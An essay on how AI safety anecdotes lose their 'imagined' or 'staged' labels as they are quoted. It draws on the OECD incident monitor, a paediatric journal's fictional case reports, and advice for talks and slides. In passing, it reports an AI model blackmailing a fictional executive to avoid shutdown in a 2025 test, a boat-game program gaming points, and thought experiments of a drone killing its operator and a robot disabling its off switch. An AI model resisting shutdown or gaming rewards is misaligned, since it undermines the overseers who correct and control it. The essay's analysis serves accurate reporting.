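The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that covers AI incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). A thought experiment is neither, because no event has occurred.

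The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models label news events. One model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each news article about the event, and the monitor uses the most common classification. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. The OECD doesn't independently check what the articles claim.

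OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown*, the monitor's page on the 2025 shutdown and blackmail experiments, is only partly right. It correctly classes the experiments as a hazard, because no direct harm has occurred but such behaviour could plausibly lead to some. The machine-written summary begins with the words "Research experiments", so readers learn that the events took place in research. But it then reports that models "issued blackmail threats against engineers" and calls this "unexpected autonomy".

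The summary does not mention that Anthropic invented the engineer, and the page lists "Workers" among the affected stakeholders. The explanation of the classification also refers to the models "threatening operators", which sounds like the people who actually run them. A reader who relies on the classification won't be misled, but one who copies the sentence about the engineers will report a staged test as a real threat.

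Neither database has a class for staged tests. The closest match in Atherton and McGregor's guide is a paper that demonstrates a weakness without any real attack, which counts as an issue. In the OECD's scheme, the case of the invented engineer is in the same class as a real missile launch. OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) covers a test in California in which a real drone found a "digital threat" and fired a real missile under human supervision. Nobody was harmed, so hazard is the only class left for it. A reader who half remembers the 2023 story and searches for an Air Force drone could find this entry and think it confirms the story.

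It is unclear whether the monitor ever listed the 2023 story itself. It used older classification software then, and the OECD has since been reviewing its early entries. The current method can also leave corrections out of the original entry, because a model writes the summary when an event enters the monitor and the system collects further articles for only four days. Hamilton's correction came quickly enough to fall within that window, but an ordinary correction, published weeks later, would not. The OECD warns that late articles may appear as separate events.

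### A medical journal's invented patients

Doctors learn partly from case reports, which describe what happened to a single patient. Since 2000 the Canadian journal *Paediatrics & Child Health* has published short columns that usually open with a case and then give teaching points. In early 2026 it corrected 138 of them to add that the cases were fictional, according to Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published for 25* (2026).

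The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Separating fact from fiction* (2026), a joint statement with the journal, says that the authors invented the cases as teaching tools, as the programme behind the columns had asked, and that nobody meant to mislead. But the columns had no disclaimer, and the society conceded that readers had understandably thought the patients were real.

The label appeared in the instructions to authors, where few readers would look, but not in the articles. Retraction Watch found that instructions dated 2015 told authors to describe "a fictional case". The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes the Retraction Watch report at length in a 2026 blog post with the same title.

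For most of the columns this may have done little harm. The editor-in-chief told Retraction Watch that nearly all of them were about well-known conditions, for which nobody would cite an individual case. The exception was "Baby boy blue", a 2010 column about an infant who showed signs of opioid exposure through breast milk while his mother was taking codeine. One of its authors later admitted to the New Yorker that the case was made up. David Juurlink, a Toronto pharmacologist who had spent more than ten years examining the claim, said the only other published case was from 2006 and had appeared in three journals, so anyone counting patients would have found two babies when at most one was real.

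The editor was too optimistic about citations. Gizmodo reported that other journals had cited at least 61 of the columns a total of 218 times. The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’: Pediatric journal’s fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies* counted at least 117 citations. Its headline figure could mislead because it comes from 2,194 citations of the papers that had cited the columns, and many of those later authors were probably interested in something else in the papers.

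The journal later added the same correction to all 138 columns. Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrics professor whose paper was among them, told the bureau that her examples were real. She thought the journal had acted too fast to have checked, and wanted it to review the papers one by one. If she is right, the journal labelled real cases as invented while trying to fix the opposite mistake.

Authors can prevent this confusion by labelling a case as real or hypothetical when they write it, because they know then whether it happened. Nobody can now label the tank detector story with certainty, and Hamilton's scenario still has no known author.

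Papers on AI mostly do better than the Canadian journal, because they at least include a label. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the word "fictional" once, and Anthropic's June 2025 study has a note near the top. Both labels are accurate, but someone who sees only a sentence quoted from elsewhere in either paper will miss the label.

### Sentences that stay true on their own

People quote, clip and summarise, so the safest approach is to make each vivid sentence true even when copied alone. Atherton and McGregor's similar "cold-reader" rule for the database requires a title to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the source. Their rule is mainly about unfamiliar names and places, but the same test can be used to check that a title makes clear whether the story happened.

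Before labelling a case, the writer has to know what kind it is, which usually depends on what system ran, if any, and who could have been hurt. If nothing ran, the case is imagined. If a real system ran and the only possible victim was a fictional character, the case was a staged test, or perhaps a game.

A label is harder to drop when it contains the sentence's main verb. If someone cuts the first four words of "In a thought experiment, a robot disabled its off switch", what remains is a complete but false sentence. Cutting the first two words of "Russell imagines a robot that disables its off switch" leaves only a fragment, so whoever shortens it has to rewrite it and may notice that they are presenting a thought experiment as an event.

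In a staged test, "fictional" should describe the person or company that the testers invented. Fortune wrote "a fictional test", although the test was the only part that was real.

The table applies this to four of the stories.

| Story | Short version that misleads | Version that stays true alone |
|---|---|---|
| The drone | An Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation. | The drone that kills its operator to win points comes from a thought experiment, which a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 as if it were a test. |
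| The coffee robot | A robot that was fetching coffee disabled its off switch. | Stuart Russell imagines a robot that disables its off switch so that nobody can stop it fetching the coffee. |
| The blackmail test | An AI blackmailed an engineer who wanted to shut it down. | In a 2025 test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive who was planning to shut it down. |
| The boat race | An AI boat went round in circles and caught fire. | In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing video game by circling for points instead of finishing the race. |

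"A colonel described a drone that kills its operator" is true, but a reader could still take it for a report of a real event, because people describe real drones too. "A colonel described a thought experiment in which a drone kills its operator" is clearer. It also avoids the word "simulation", because the Air Force told Full Fact that the case was a thought experiment and not a simulation.

The sentence about blackmail gives no percentage because the rates depended heavily on how Anthropic set up the story. A percentage would need a second sentence to explain this, and people would most likely copy the figure without the explanation.

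An edit can still make any of these sentences false, such as deleting "fictional" from the third. But people are less likely to delete a word from the middle of a sentence by accident than to leave out an introduction two paragraphs earlier.

Writers who discover that they have passed on a false version can likewise put the correction where the claim is. Willison did this well with the drone quotation.

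### Slides and talks

People lose track of labels faster in a talk than in a paper, because they can't look back. They also photograph slides and crop the photographs. If the label is in the speaker's notes or in a heading above the picture, the picture can easily end up online without it.

Screenshots also outlive corrections. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) examined an Instagram post from 2 June that showed a screenshot of Vice's headline. The post was still up on 6 June, four days after Hamilton's correction. Vice could change its article, but it couldn't change other people's pictures of it. (As Lead Stories gives the headline, "Kills" has no quotation marks, which suggests that Vice added them later.)

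The label on a slide should be inside the image, close to whatever people will want to photograph. A picture of the paperclip machine could have "Imagined: nobody has built this" written across it. A chart of blackmail rates could have "real models, made-up company" between the bars and the title. A clip of the CoastRunners boat hardly needs a label, since anyone can see that it is a video game, but adding the name of the game and the year would help people find the source.

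Speakers should be careful with realistic pictures of invented cases. A photorealistic image of a burning communication tower looks like evidence regardless of its caption, and a rough drawing would illustrate the point just as well.

Here is a made-up opening for a talk, of a kind that would be easy to write in good faith:

> AI systems already cheat. A boat went round in circles until it caught fire. A military drone killed its operator for getting in its way. A robot fetching coffee disabled its own off switch. Last year a chatbot blackmailed the engineer who was going to shut it down.

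The five sentences are all in the same confident tone, and the first one promises that everything after it is a fact. Two of the four stories never happened. The boat was in a game, and the engineer was a character in a test. A better version would be:

In 2016 a program playing a boat-racing video game went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. In 2025 the AI model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in a test its makers wrote. Stuart Russell asks us to imagine a robot that is told to fetch coffee and disables its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

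This version is 14 words longer and has one fewer story. The drone is gone because it makes the same point as the coffee robot and would need its own correction, which would take time and leave the audience thinking about the Air Force. The boat and the test now come first, as things that real systems did, and the imagined case follows with its reason. A speaker who runs short of time can stop after the second sentence without misleading anyone.

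### Whether a label weakens the story

Many speakers will prefer the first version, which presents the case as an event, because it is quicker and "a military drone killed its operator" gets a stronger reaction than "Stuart Russell asks us to imagine". Their worry that labelling the case as hypothetical will weaken its effect is reasonable, and there is a little evidence on both sides.

One person who used Krakovna's list recalled that, before it existed, they often had to come up with an example in the middle of a conversation. They were confident that the example was representative but couldn't be sure that it had actually happened, and this often detracted from their point. With the list, they could name a case and show the source. An invented case can therefore weaken a speaker's point, at least with listeners who care whether it is real. This speaker solved the problem by citing a sourced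 case, not by leaving the label off an invented one. This is a single recollection from someone who already liked the list.

In the experiment by Hartung and colleagues, by contrast, telling people that a short story was true or fictional made no difference to how they read it. But the experiment did not ask readers to change their minds about a risk. A label could make people less worried about robots even if they were just as absorbed in the coffee story.

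Gelman thinks a label doesn't go far enough. An author can make an invented case fit the lesson, whereas a real case "is constrained by reality" and may contain something the author hadn't expected. He would prefer doctors to use real patients' cases and change the names and details. When a reader pressed him, he agreed that a label makes a fictional case acceptable, but he still wanted journals to print real ones. Juurlink, who called the Canadian columns fabrications, also has no objection to fictional teaching cases if the journal labels them as fictional.

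Another commenter, who seems to be a doctor, replied that true stories get altered too, because patients tell their history differently to different people and whoever retells it edits it again. The commenter found a clean, invented case useful for beginners, provided that everyone knows it is invented.

Gelman's objection is stronger for AI than the commenter allowed. Someone describing a real case can change only so much, because other people saw it. OpenAI's researchers couldn't have claimed that their boat resented them, since anyone can watch the video, but whoever invented the drone story could give the drone any motive the plot needed. Gelman's remedy of using a real case instead doesn't work for thought experiments about future machines, because no real cases exist yet. The best a speaker can do with those is label them and give an argument.

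A third commenter on the same post suggested describing a typical case instead of inventing a particular patient. A journal could write that "a typical case would be" a child with a certain history, then list the symptoms doctors should expect. Writers on AI can do the same, as in "A robot that is certain of its errand could have a reason to disable its off switch." This sentence gives the whole idea without describing a particular robot or incident, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a report of something that happened.

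### Tested advice and guesswork

No experiment has compared labels on stories about AI, so all of this advice rests on research into other subjects or on judgement. The best-supported advice is to get the wording right at the source. The studies of health press releases strongly suggest that this works, although they were only observational. An AI company should therefore do more good by writing "a fictional executive" in its own announcement than by complaining about the coverage afterwards.

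The language models in Kwon's tests lost the label less often when it had a place of its own. This is some evidence for giving databases a fixed field where an editor has to choose between "imagined", "staged" and "observed". With such a field, an editor would have had to decide which label fit the boat, and the OECD's page on the blackmail tests could have shown "staged" beside "hazard".

There is a fairly good argument against relying on one warning at the start. A general warning didn't help Marsh and Fazio's readers, who did better only when they had to check every sentence. Putting a label in every sentence might have much less effect than that, because people would only be reading the labels, not checking the sentences.

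The other recommendations are matters of judgement: writing sentences that stay true when quoted alone, putting the label inside the image, marking a case as imagined with a verb that can't be cut from the sentence, and presenting real cases before imagined ones. They are based on how the stories lost their labels, which is a reason to expect them to help but doesn't show that they do. Following them would waste very little effort if they turn out not to help.

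Researchers could easily test this by giving one group the first version of the talk and another group the second, then asking a week later which events had happened and how worried people were about AI. The first answer would show whether people remembered the labels, and the second whether the labels made the talk less worrying. A speaker can try a cruder check the evening before a talk by asking a language model to summarise the text in two sentences. If the summary presents the coffee robot as a real event, the label was too easy to lose.
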